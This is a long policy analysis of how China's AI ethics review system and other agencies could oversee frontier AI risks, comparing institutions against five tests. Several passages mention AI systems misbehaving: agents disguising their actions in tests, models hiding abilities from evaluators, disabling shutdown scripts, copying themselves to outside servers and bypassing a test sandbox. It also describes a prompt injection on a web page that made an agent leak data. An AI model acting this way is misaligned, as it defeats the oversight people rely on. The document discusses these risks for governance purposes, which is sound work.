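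The table applies the entry to the earlier examples, with invented sizes. It adds a retailer that adapts a downloaded model and a real case from a second Fudan University report, *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao Xu, Jiang Tianjiao and colleagues, 2026). The report describes how researchers in 2022 altered an AI system for medical research so that it designed toxic molecules, producing 40,000 potential chemical weapons within hours.

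| Project | Computing operations | Would the entry cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou coding agent: 100 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes, before training starts |
| Shanghai biology model: 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | Only if the company expects or finds dangerous skills |
| Retailer's shopping assistant: a downloaded model of 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion more tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | No, if the downloaded model has passed re-review; otherwise possibly |
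| Power company's dispatch agent, built on a bought model | Far below the threshold | Usually not, but the existing entry on autonomous systems does |
| Medical model altered to design poisons | Probably far below the threshold | Yes, because the plan states the aim |

The entry could miss the biology model, which needs less than a hundredth of the computing threshold. Whether the entry covers it depends on which abilities its developer expects or chooses to test for. A computing threshold alone would miss the model completely, but a rule based only on abilities would be hard to apply to the Hangzhou model, which nobody can test before it exists.

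The entry would cover too much if read literally. For example, if the retailer built its shopping assistant on a downloaded foreign model that has hacking skills and has never passed a Chinese re-review, five outside experts would have to review the assistant. Thousands of companies could be in the same position. The ministries could avoid this by having one institution test each widely used open model once and letting everyone who adapts that model rely on the result.

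The computing figure would also become outdated. As developers train larger models, it would cover more projects that are no longer at the frontier, and as training becomes more efficient, it would miss a growing number of capable models. Yao Xu and colleagues describe the general difficulty that regulators who wait may miss the chance to intervene, while those who tighten the rules too early, having misjudged the technology, may hold back useful work.

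This is a good reason to put the threshold in a list that ministries can revise every year. Concordia AI reports that two articles in state media in April 2026 opposed a single national AI law partly because it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology, a criticism that applies much less to a list. Concordia AI also reports that legal scholars at Nanjing University published a draft AI law the same month, with a high-risk category defined partly by what a system can do. Their examples include large-scale dissemination, social mobilisation and automated decision-making, but not self-replication or help with weapons. The draft shows that some Chinese legal scholars are comfortable with rules based on a system's abilities, although they were mostly thinking of other abilities.

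Even if frontier models were added to the list, a company with a chatbot filed with the regulator could still use the Article 26 exemption. The industry ministry could close that gap by announcing that a filing qualifies a project for the exemption only if the regulator has tested for the dangers that put the project on the list.

### Standards, provincial rules and guidelines

Even with a new entry, the expert panel would mostly read the committee's opinion and the applicant's papers. Better standards could add evidence to those papers. Article 4 supports national, industry and group standards on AI ethics, and encourages companies, universities and others to help write and test them. Concordia AI reports that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan standards on ethics risk assessment, committees, service centres, review procedures and the technical skills that reviewers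 need. It expects details like these to determine how much the 2026 AI Measures achieve.

The planned standard on risk assessment could restore the references to misuse and abuse that the ministries deleted from Article 12. It could also have frontier developers report their computing budget and the results of hacking, biology and shutdown tests on their previous model. Developers could then state when they will repeat those tests during training, and which results would make them stop training. No published plan is this detailed, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found that Chinese plans for technical standards included frontier risks in early 2025.

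Wei Yiming, the ethics expert who called for tools such as deepfake detection, supports the general approach. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao Yian, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Ethics governance needs both institutional rules and technical support." It also lists inadequate technical means, incomplete standards and a shortage of professional tools among the problems the Measures address.

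CAICT says a serious obstacle is that the industry has not agreed on test methods, datasets or measures, so results from different institutions are hard to compare. CAICT also thinks it is hard to calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons, although under Article 13 committees are expected to consider how likely a risk is.

Standard-setters could reasonably start without a pass mark. If every developer ran the same tests and handed over the full results, committees could at least compare models. Waiting for complete standards can delay oversight. According to Yang and colleagues in the Fudan report on superintelligence, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to make the start of its high-risk AI rules depend on whether the technical standards were ready, because the standards were late. Chinese ministries could avoid a similar delay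 by asking for the best available tests now and improving them later.

Provinces could act sooner, because Article 34 lets provincial authorities and central departments write their own detailed rules. Chongqing extended ethics review to AI in a December 2024 guideline, before national AI rules existed. Zhejiang, for example, could require capability evaluations from every applicant above a certain size. It probably could not add entries to the re-review list, because Article 21 gives that task to the ministries, but it could ask for more evidence at the first review.

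A developer might avoid a strict provincial rule by moving to a province with looser ones. Yao Xu and colleagues warn that companies may train models in countries with loose rules, and that governments may then compete to lower their standards. Provinces that want to attract AI companies have the same incentive. A provincial rule would therefore be more useful as a trial for a national standard than as a lasting substitute for one.

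Article 34 also allows scientific and technical societies to write guidelines for their own fields. The guideline on AI medical imaging that the science ministry published could serve as a template. It distinguishes training data from pre-training data, including data from outside medicine, so its drafters had considered how developers build a model long before any doctor uses it. A guideline for frontier models could set out what reviewers need to see before the main training run, before an agent gets new tools and before a company publishes the weights. It would also help settle where one project ends and the next begins. Companies could ignore the guideline without penalty, but a committee could cite it when asking for dangerous-capability tests.

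### Specialist service centres

Article 11 lets provincial authorities and central departments set up 专业性 ("specialised") service centres at suitable institutions. One of these could focus on frontier models and employ its own engineers to run those tests on secure computers. The rules already allow this, but there appears to be no official plan for such a centre. The closest to one is CAICT's statement, reported by Concordia AI, that it would explore setting up an AI ethics review centre. CAICT has relevant experience, since its researchers have already reproduced dangerous behaviour in some frontier models.

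China would need at least two such centres. Article 11 bars a centre from doing both the first review and the re-review of the same project, so a second centre would have to do the re-review. This would cost more, but two teams running their own tests would be less likely to both miss a dangerous ability.

Chinese researchers have already built tools that the centres could use to find behaviour that a project plan would not reveal. Yang Min's team at Fudan University developed AutoControl Arena, which automatically builds test environments for agents. The files, databases and tools in each environment run as ordinary code, so they behave consistently, while a language model supplies the dialogue and other changing details. Concordia AI's summary reports that weaker agents in these tests caused harm through incompetence, whereas stronger ones sometimes disguised what they were doing. Researchers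 at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile separately gave ten frontier models tasks that they could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time.

The Hangzhou company could still avoid a specialist centre by using its own committee. But under Article 12 a project goes to a service centre if the committee is 无法胜任 ("not competent") to review it, and the Measures do not define competence. The planned standard on reviewers' skills could define it. If the standard required reviewers of any frontier project to have experience of capability evaluations, most company committees would have to pass such projects to a centre. This would take the first decision away from the developer without amending the Measures. This reading is an inference, and the industry ministry would probably have to confirm it before companies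 took it seriously.

A centre funded by developers' fees would have a reason to please them. The provincial authority could reduce this problem by choosing the centre itself and setting a fee that does not depend on the result. Developers may also object to handing over their most valuable software. Testers could work on the developer's premises, but they would then depend on the developer for computers and access, so the authority would need to guarantee both.

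### Outside evaluation and incident reports

A committee can already make an outside evaluation a condition of approval. The ten departments would have to amend the Measures to require one of every frontier developer, because neither the application rules nor the follow-up rules do so. The scientists in Venice and London wanted outside checks of this kind. Sheehan and Singer also consider a highly effective evaluation system critical if China wants to make frontier AI safer "without the need for heavy-handed regulatory interventions". They add that the science of measuring AI risks is still fairly immature, in China and elsewhere. Their argument supports testing in general but doesn't settle which authority should require it.

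The usual proposal is to test a model before release. This would not cover the Hangzhou company's coding agent, which the company never plans to release. A better rule would require testing before anyone, including the developer's own engineers, uses a model outside a closed test environment, and again before the developer publishes the weights.

Even a good evaluation will miss things, so reviewers also need to hear about problems that emerge later. At present, project leads report changes in risk to their own committee, and the rules do not require the committee to pass individual reports to the government. CAICT finds that information about vulnerabilities, past cases and defences is scattered among companies, with no platform for sharing it. It also finds no agreed process for reporting, assessing and fixing problems. Yao Xu and colleagues list incident reporting among the tools that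 experts in different countries are trying to agree on. A Chinese standards body has issued guidelines on AI emergency response, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they mention frontier risks only briefly.

A reporting rule could require developers to notify the authorities within three days if a model:

- disables or avoids a shutdown or monitoring system
- gains access to a computer system without permission
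- hides a dangerous ability from an evaluator
- gives a user working instructions for a weapon that could kill large numbers of people

The rule should cover cases that do no damage, because they can reveal a danger before it causes harm. If the authorities then sent anonymous summaries to every committee and service centre, the power company's reviewers could learn that the model inside their dispatch agent had once disabled a shutdown script.

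Developers who expect punishment may stop looking for incidents. To avoid this, the ministries could promise not to penalise companies for incidents they report promptly, while penalising companies that conceal them. Finding incidents is also becoming easier. Researchers at Tianjin University have built AIR, a system that monitors an agent, contains failures and writes new rules to prevent similar ones. Concordia AI reports that AIR has success rates above 90% for detecting incidents, repairing the damage and eradicating the cause, though a model that tries to hide its actions may be harder to catch.

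Yang and colleagues propose that AI systems report on themselves. In their design, a monitor measures how badly the running model predicts each piece of the text it is processing, compares this with a reference model and adds up the differences. If the total passes a set limit, the system pauses. A second program then checks for conflicting duties, such as saving someone's life by breaking down a door and respecting the owner's property. Conflicts it cannot resolve go to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public, which has the final say. Yang and colleagues hope to detect at least 90% of ethical conflicts and suggest introducing the system in three stages over three years, beginning with sensitive fields such as hospitals and financial supervision.

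Their committee would rule on dilemmas in running systems, not on whether a developer may start a project. The monitor also seems poorly suited to extreme risks, because it measures how unfamiliar a situation is to the model, not how dangerous it is. Coding agents copy files to servers every day, so one that was copying itself might not trigger the alarm. Missing one conflict in ten may be acceptable for everyday dilemmas, but that rate would be far too high for escape attempts.

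### A binding veto for the expert panel

In practice, the expert panel can already veto listed work, but the committee formally makes the final decision. A clearer Article 24 would bar the committee from approving a project the panel had rejected. The article could also let the panel demand tests, attach conditions and suspend work while it investigates.

The ministries might not be able to make this change alone. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, only laws, administrative regulations and State Council decisions can create new licences at national level. A government-organised panel with a formal power to forbid private research would resemble a licensing authority, so a developer could argue that the ministries had created a licence through their own rules. A veto that could withstand this challenge would probably need a State Council regulation or an amendment to the Science and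 Technology Progress Law.

A practical objection is that the experts could become too cautious, because the public might blame them for approving a dangerous project, while they would not bear the losses from delaying a safe one. Officials who wanted a national champion to succeed might instead push them to be too lenient. Letting the company's committee keep the final word would solve neither problem, since that committee has an even clearer interest in the result.

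Yao Xu and colleagues do not discuss expert re-review, but their proposals suggest how governments could limit such a power. They want firm red lines for dangers that no country could tolerate, including a systemic loss of control over highly autonomous systems and AI attacks on critical infrastructure. For less sensitive uses, they prefer flexible supervision that allows different approaches. On that principle, the experts could veto a project only when tests showed that a model had crossed a red line or come close to it. The developer could appeal to a different panel.

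### The case against relying on ethics review

Few people have argued directly for or against using ethics review to oversee frontier AI, so this section draws the arguments on both sides from writing on related questions.

The system's history is an argument against using it to oversee the most dangerous risks of frontier models. The 2023 Measures list research on human participants first, research on animals second, and third, work that involves neither but may still endanger health, public order or the environment. In a medical trial, the committee knows roughly who might be harmed and can check that they have agreed to take part, but nobody can ask for the consent of everyone an engineered epidemic might reach. The third category shows that the drafters meant the system to cover more than trials, but it doesn't give committees any experience of judging such risks.

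Yang and colleagues support attention to ethics at every stage of an AI system's life, but they think this should not mean putting the whole life cycle under ethics review. They argue that the tools for governing each stage easily turn into reports, audit records and checklists, which they call 纸面合规 ("paper compliance"), and that fixed stages fit poorly with models that keep changing and move from one use to another. They also argue that ethics lacks the binding force of law, and that turning it into laws, institutions or engineering rules will still not be enough to deal with superintelligence.

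CAICT describes a similar weakness inside large companies, where AI safety usually belongs to one business department that struggles to coordinate the engineers, lawyers and IT staff it needs. An ethics committee could easily end up in the same position. This objection applies more strongly to asking for longer risk assessments than to asking for tests, because a company can improve the wording of an assessment without changing the model, but would find it harder to explain away a failed shutdown test.

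Smaller companies have more to lose from delay. A start-up with enough money for six months would spend a third of that time waiting for two 30-day reviews. China Daily argues that the new services for risk monitoring, testing and certification will reduce compliance costs, especially for small and medium-sized businesses, and Article 5 promises these businesses more help with ethics review. A high computing threshold would also exempt most of them. But the Shanghai biology company is small and may still build something very dangerous, so free or subsidised testing would suit it better than an exemption.

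Committees may also spend their time on more familiar problems. *通用模型的伦理与治理* (Teng, Wang and Wang, 2022), an early Chinese paper on the ethics of general-purpose models, lists uncertainty, truthfulness, reliability, bias, toxicity, fairness, privacy and environmental effects in its abstract, but not loss of control. Official ethics policy still has much the same emphasis. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes a July plan, prepared under the industry ministry's guidance, that calls for tiered control of risks and promotes technologies for explaining AI decisions, protecting privacy and reducing bias. CSET summarises the purpose of the draft AI rules as preventing technology from endangering human lives or undermining "the Communist Party-led social order". A committee that is nervous about politics might examine threats to that order much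 more closely than threats to human lives.

However, people who work on AI ethics can change their minds about what matters. Wang Yingchun, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, praised the Safety Framework three years later for making human control its central aim.

### The case for using it

Ethics review already has committees, procedures, a national register and two ministries in charge. A new authority for frontier AI would need staff, legal powers and the cooperation of developers before it could review any projects. The ethics system is also still taking shape, so it is easier to change now than it will be once companies and officials have settled into a routine. Concordia AI notes that the ministries strengthened the duty to set up committees in the final AI rules by removing the phrase "where conditions permit", which had qualified it in the draft.

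Loss of control is also a more familiar concern in Chinese AI ethics than the sceptics suggest. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the first hint of specific frontier safety concerns in Chinese policy discussions to the 2021 ethical norms, which came from an expert committee of the science ministry. Senior leaders had spoken of "controllable" AI before then, but the context suggested they meant national security and China's own control over the technology. In 2025, CCID still listed loss of control among the ethical risks of AI. An ethics committee that asked about shutdown tests would therefore be following existing official thinking.

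Another advantage of ethics review is its timing. Yao Xu and colleagues report that several experts at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference wanted governments to address safety during development and deployment instead of repairing the damage afterwards. The experts feared that risks could rise sharply once a model's abilities passed certain thresholds. An ethics committee can act before a model reaches those thresholds, by refusing the training plan or making the next stage depend on test results.

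Ethics review also covers universities, hospitals and research institutes as well as companies. This matters for cases like the altered medical model of 2022, which was a research exercise with no product or customers. Rules for public AI services would not have covered it, but an ethics committee would have seen the researchers' intention in their application. Yao Xu and colleagues complain that ethics review and risk controls have fallen behind as AI makes biological research more powerful, and that most biosecurity oversight still relies on self-discipline. This supports improving ethics review in biology, where laboratories already know how to work with it.

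Finally, a test result cannot determine what to do. Suppose an evaluation finds that the Shanghai company's model would speed up vaccine research by a year and also help a trained biologist make a virus more dangerous. Security engineers can measure both effects, but someone still has to decide whether the benefit justifies the danger to people who had no say. Ethics committees exist to make this kind of decision, though many are not yet ready to judge a case like this.

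Ethics committees would not have to make the decision alone. Geopolitechs compares the continuing supervision in the 2026 AI Measures to the regulation of pharmaceuticals and medical research. In medicine, an ethics committee decides whether a trial may begin, and a drug regulator then uses the results to decide whether to approve the drug for sale.

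## Other Chinese institutions that could oversee frontier AI instead

China has no regulator for frontier models comparable to its drug regulator. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where the people who know how to test models mostly can't give orders and the agencies with that authority lack the staff to run tests. The Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planning agency), the police and the military all have a stake in frontier AI, but none has a clear mandate to evaluate its risks. Most of the bodies that could take over oversight from ethics committees would need new powers, new expertise or both.

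### The Cyberspace Administration

The Cyberspace Administration is the strongest candidate. The law firm CMS's guide, *AI laws and regulation in China*, describes it as the lead authority on AI, in charge of both rule-making and enforcement. It already sees models before the public does, through its filing process.

It has also taken an interest in extreme risks. It guided the Safety Framework and organises the World Internet Conference, where Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report on AI safety. According to Concordia AI, they warned of cyberattacks, weapons misuse, loss of control and threats to "human survival". Concordia AI also reported, in the headline of its 10 September 2026 briefing, that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

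Little of this has become binding. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had not hurried to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and kept its influence through TC260's yearly revisions of the Safety Framework. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou called at the group's first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for the year, published four days later, include agent safety, guardrails and the grading of applications, but no tests of models' hacking skills or weapons knowledge. As of early December, the Cyberspace Administration does not appear to have announced any plan to add such tests to filing.

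Adding them would be fairly easy, because the officials who handle filings already test models by asking them questions. The officials could also run a simulated network attack, like the one the British and American institutes gave Kimi K3, and hold back a model that performed too well. That would catch a dangerous public chatbot, but not the Hangzhou company's in-house agent or the Shanghai company's downloadable biology model, unless the Cyberspace Administration also gained power over research.

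Security agencies can act much faster than an ethics committee. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, the industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In mid-March the national cyber emergency team described how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security published a user's manual a week later, and TC260 drafted a guide to installing, running and removing the software. But the agencies were reacting to software that people had already installed.

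They may also be more concerned with foreign models than with Chinese ones. The Straits Times reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. An agency focused mainly on threats from foreign models has less reason to question a Chinese company's training run.

### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

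On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the NDRC and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines are meant to help agents grow in an orderly way and to carry out the State Council's plan to spread AI through the economy, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) links them to Beijing's push for widespread AI use by 2027. Officials with those aims are unlikely to tell many developers to stop.

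Even so, the agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Straits Times lists it beside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, which suggests the drafters had in mind a running agent that malfunctions or is hijacked. A model that hid its abilities during training would fit the phrase less well.

The guidelines cover development as well as use, so unlike filing, they can apply to the Hangzhou company's agent while it stays in-house. But their legal force is weak. They are formally "implementation opinions" (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development*, 2026), which set policy but normally carry no penalties of their own. Under them, developers should improve their ability to detect and block misbehaviour, but a company whose agent ignored a stop command would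 not need anyone's permission to keep running it.

The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, though its standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. Because these assessments are optional, a company is less likely to commission one if it has something to hide.

### Two benchmarks under one ministry

In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, an institute under the industry ministry, began recruiting companies and experts to build a benchmark, or fixed set of tests, for comparing generative AI models. The institute argued that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The plan covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.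 Testers would combine human checks with automated stress tests, including fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of unexpected inputs.

The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The institute probably took this list from the national standard used for filing, which has the same number of risks and categories. The list includes no test of weapons skills or resistance to shutdown. The planned tests for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) would still be an improvement. They would measure how easily a user can make a model answer a forbidden question, but not how useful the answer would be to someone building a weapon.

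CAICT, which belongs to the same ministry, has a more relevant benchmark. Version 2.0, released in February 2026, covers deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT has been slower to publish results on these subjects. In 2025 it published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models, and its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. Many of those agents did not reliably refuse malicious tasks. Concordia AI found that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of version 2.0, and it could not tell when CAICT would test the rest.

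A company can still train or release a model after a bad score on either benchmark. But both institutes answer to the ministry that leads AI ethics review. The ministry could therefore ask committees to obtain CAICT's frontier results without negotiating with another agency, though it does not appear to have done so.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under official supervision while the authorities relax some rules or forgive some mistakes. (The sandbox that Kimi K3 bypassed is a different thing, a sealed software environment for testing.) 央广网 reports that Li Yangchun, who described the Safety Framework's testing system, praised sandbox supervision for giving innovators room to make and correct errors. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, recommended it for much the same reason in a 2026 Legal Daily interview,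 *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*.

This leniency suits a hospital chatbot whose mistakes a doctor can correct, but not a model whose first serious mistake may be irreversible. A sandbox for frontier models would need stricter terms. For example, officials might give the developer a quicker decision in return for the power to test the model at every stage and halt the work. That would be much closer supervision than a yearly follow-up review. However, the companies with the riskiest projects could decline to join, and China does not appear to have a sandbox for frontier training.

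### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Of all the candidates, the China AI Safety and Development Association has the most knowledge of extreme risks but the least authority. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who signed several of the scientists' statements, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. The Carnegie Endowment traces the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s, and describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council.

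In July 2025 the association reissued voluntary safety commitments that CAICT had organised earlier, with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. A company's signature is a poor guide to what it will do, since DeepSeek later decided to commission an outside risk assessment and the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments failed to fulfil them.

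The association cannot order a test or stop a project. It could more realistically nominate specialists in deception or biological misuse, whom ethics review lacks, to the expert panels.

### The Cybersecurity Law and emergency planning

Article 20, added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring, evaluation and security oversight. Because legislators put it in the chapter on support and promotion, Concordia AI treats it as a policy signal that creates no new duties for developers. Zhi calls the new AI provisions a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. These views are compatible, because ministries can cite the article when they write rules. The article also mentions ethics and security together without dividing them between agencies, so agencies working on either can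 cite it in their favor.

Emergency planning is further along. In September 2025 TC260 published guidelines on AI emergencies, which cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. Under the guidelines, companies should form response teams, hold drills, monitor their systems and notify regulators of significant incidents. They should also rank each incident on a four-level scale based on the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society.

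If the Hangzhou company's agent copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing, the company might put the incident on the lowest level, because it would have interrupted no service, cost little money and harmed nobody. Yet the incident would be closer to loss of control than a large data breach would be. The guidelines' suggested responses, such as suspending a service or retraining a model, would not reach the copy. Concordia AI says the guidelines do not mention loss of control, but thinks they build habits that companies could later apply to frontier risks.

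After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for the US and Chinese governments to communicate about AI incidents (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Chinese officials can use it to warn the Americans only about incidents they know of, and if the model is unreleased, they depend on the developer to tell them.

### Plans for an AI law

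A national law could give any of these bodies the powers it lacks. In 2025, official plans suggested no hurry to pass one, according to *AI Safety in China #21*. That changed the following year:

- On 11 May 2026 the State Council's legislative plan called for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The national legislature's plan, published the same day, was more cautious. It asked for research and drafting, with deliberation to follow as circumstances allowed.
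- On 31 July an NDRC spokesman promised to speed up the AI Law, as IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported.
- In August Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation.
- On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC promised faster work on "basic and comprehensive" legislation, along with safety standards and ethics norms for AI's whole life cycle. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no unified AI law.

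The whole life cycle should include training, and Wang mentioned safety and ethics together, but the remark was one sentence at a press conference and doesn't determine what a law will contain.

The scholars' drafts are more explicit about extreme risks. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has outlined a new version of its model law that would make developers monitor, assess and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control, and would extend those duties to cover AI agents. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law want emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. Neither group writes for the government, but Concordia AI thinks their work makes a national law more likely to cover such risks.

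Zhi would go more slowly, making rules for particular fields until lawmakers better understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the present rules work. Lawmakers can learn some of this from local laws, which *瞭望丨AI立法地方探路* (2026), from Xinhua's magazine Liaowang, describes as scouting the way for more forward-looking safety regulation. Zhi wants to move algorithm filing and safety assessment from ministry rules to a higher level of law within three to five years. This would give the security agencies more authority, but filing would still begin at public launch unless lawmakers also changed its scope.

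They may be reluctant to do so. Concordia AI summarises an article in Science, co-written by the lead drafters of two model laws, on how China encourages innovation by regulating AI services while exempting scientific research and the open release of models. Its authors recommend "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. An AI law that kept the research exemption without an exception for frontier models would apply later than ethics review does, because it would not cover training.

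### The alternatives against the five tests

The table applies the five tests to each candidate. The entries for sandboxes and an AI law describe what they could do, since neither exists yet for frontier models.

| Institution | Duty before the danger? | Right projects? | Evidence of dangerous capability? | Independent refusal? | Later checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Yes, before work starts | Broad duty, but a narrow re-review list | Only if reviewers ask | Only for listed work | Yes, mostly from the developer's reports |
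| Filing | No, at public launch | Public services only | Mainly content tests | Yes, by the regulator | In-house tests after major updates |
| Agent guidelines | Partly, as they cover development | Agents, whatever their danger | Not required | No | By the developer |
| Industry ministry benchmarks | Possible, but no duty | Whichever models are tested | Planned by CAICT | No | Possible |
| Sandboxes | Possible | Volunteers only | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Yes, during the trial |
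| Safety association | No | Companies that sign | Has experts, but no right of access | No | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | No duty on developers | AI in general | Promises state evaluation | No | Promises state monitoring |
| Emergency guidelines | Preparation only | Mainly public services | No | No | Incident reports |
| AI law | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Ethics review is the only existing arrangement that requires approval before a company trains a model, but only filing lets a government regulator keep an ordinary large model from the public. Moving the whole task to the Cyberspace Administration under its present powers would therefore strengthen the power to refuse a model but remove the chance to do so before training.

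### How the ministries divide the work

On paper, the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI, the industry ministry develops the industry and its technical standards, and the science ministry handles ethics. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, divides the work similarly, recommending the industry ministry for talks on practical applications and the Foreign Ministry for talks on international governance.

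The division is less clear in practice. The three agencies that issued the agent guidelines also signed the 2026 AI Measures, but the science ministry did not co-issue the guidelines. The industry ministry was also building safety tests. On 19 May, less than seven weeks after the AI Measures were published, TC260, which is on the security side, issued its own guidelines on the "ethical safety" (伦理安全) of AI applications. Han Kun's list of new rules for May 2026 includes the TC260 guidelines.

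Some overlap helps because a committee can question a project before training, and the Cyberspace Administration can then examine the finished model and may notice something the committee missed. The agencies also have different blind spots. The industry ministry wants Chinese AI companies to succeed, so it may be slow to support a costly refusal. The Cyberspace Administration may tolerate delay more easily, but it has long focused on online content and could examine what a model outputs about politics more closely than what it outputs about viruses. These are guesses based on each agency's responsibilities, because neither has published a decision on a dangerous frontier model.

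The overlap is harmful when a company can use one agency's approval to avoid the other's questions, as the filing exemption already allows for some listed projects. Having two definitions of ethical risk would also let a developer choose the less demanding one.

TC260's working group is one place where the two sides already meet. Its members include Concordia AI, and its vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency team, CAICT, a police research institute and the state's information security evaluation centre. If the vice-chairs agreed on how to test a frontier model, each could take the method back to a different part of the government.

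### Joining the two routes

The most practical way to link the two reviews would be for both to accept the same test results. Suppose CAICT tests the Hangzhou company's model for hacking, help with weapons and resistance to shutdown. The ethics committee could use the report to decide whether engineers may run the model outside its test environment, and the Cyberspace Administration could use it when the company files a chatbot. The company would pay for only one evaluation, and neither reviewer would have to rely on a description of the model. Zhou Bowen has suggested exploring mutual recognition of test results between countries, and Chinese ministries could start by recognizing each other's results.

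The report would have to state the exact version of the model tested, the tools it had and whether its safeguards were on. If CAICT tested the model in March and the company kept training it until June, the Cyberspace Administration should not accept the March report in July.

If two agencies rely on the same test, they share its mistakes. When that test misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, both agencies are wrong 20% of the time, whereas two fully independent tests with the same miss rate would both miss it only 4% of the time. The real benefit of a second test would be smaller than this, because a model that detects one test may also detect another. A sensible compromise would be to share results for most models and require a second laboratory to test any model close to a red line.

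Open-weight models may need a joint body of industry, safety experts and regulators. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, propose such a body, a permanent risk assessment centre for open-source AI. It would sort models into three tiers by how capable they are and how widely they might spread. The Shanghai company's model would belong in the top tier if it could seriously help someone make a weapon. China introduced AI export controls in 2026, but Concordia AI's October briefing concluded that they would not end open-weight releases.

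The main objection to sharing these duties is that nobody may end up responsible. After a disaster, the committee could say that the regulator had accepted the test results, the regulator could say that the committee had approved the project, and CAICT could say that it had measured only what it was asked to. The gap Asia Society describes makes this a realistic worry. Putting one agency in charge would make blame easier to assign, but that agency would need both the ability to reach projects early, as ethics review does, and the technical staff of the security bodies, and no agency has both.

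The alternative is to share the evidence and give each decision to one named authority. Dai Xin of Peking University's law school told Legal Daily that AI legislation should set out who decides each matter and by what procedure. A law could let an expert panel decide whether a frontier training run may start and let the Cyberspace Administration decide whether the public may use the result. A finished model that only its developer's engineers use is a harder case, because ethics review covers it weakly and filing does not cover it at all. Lawmakers would have to specify who makes decisions about it.
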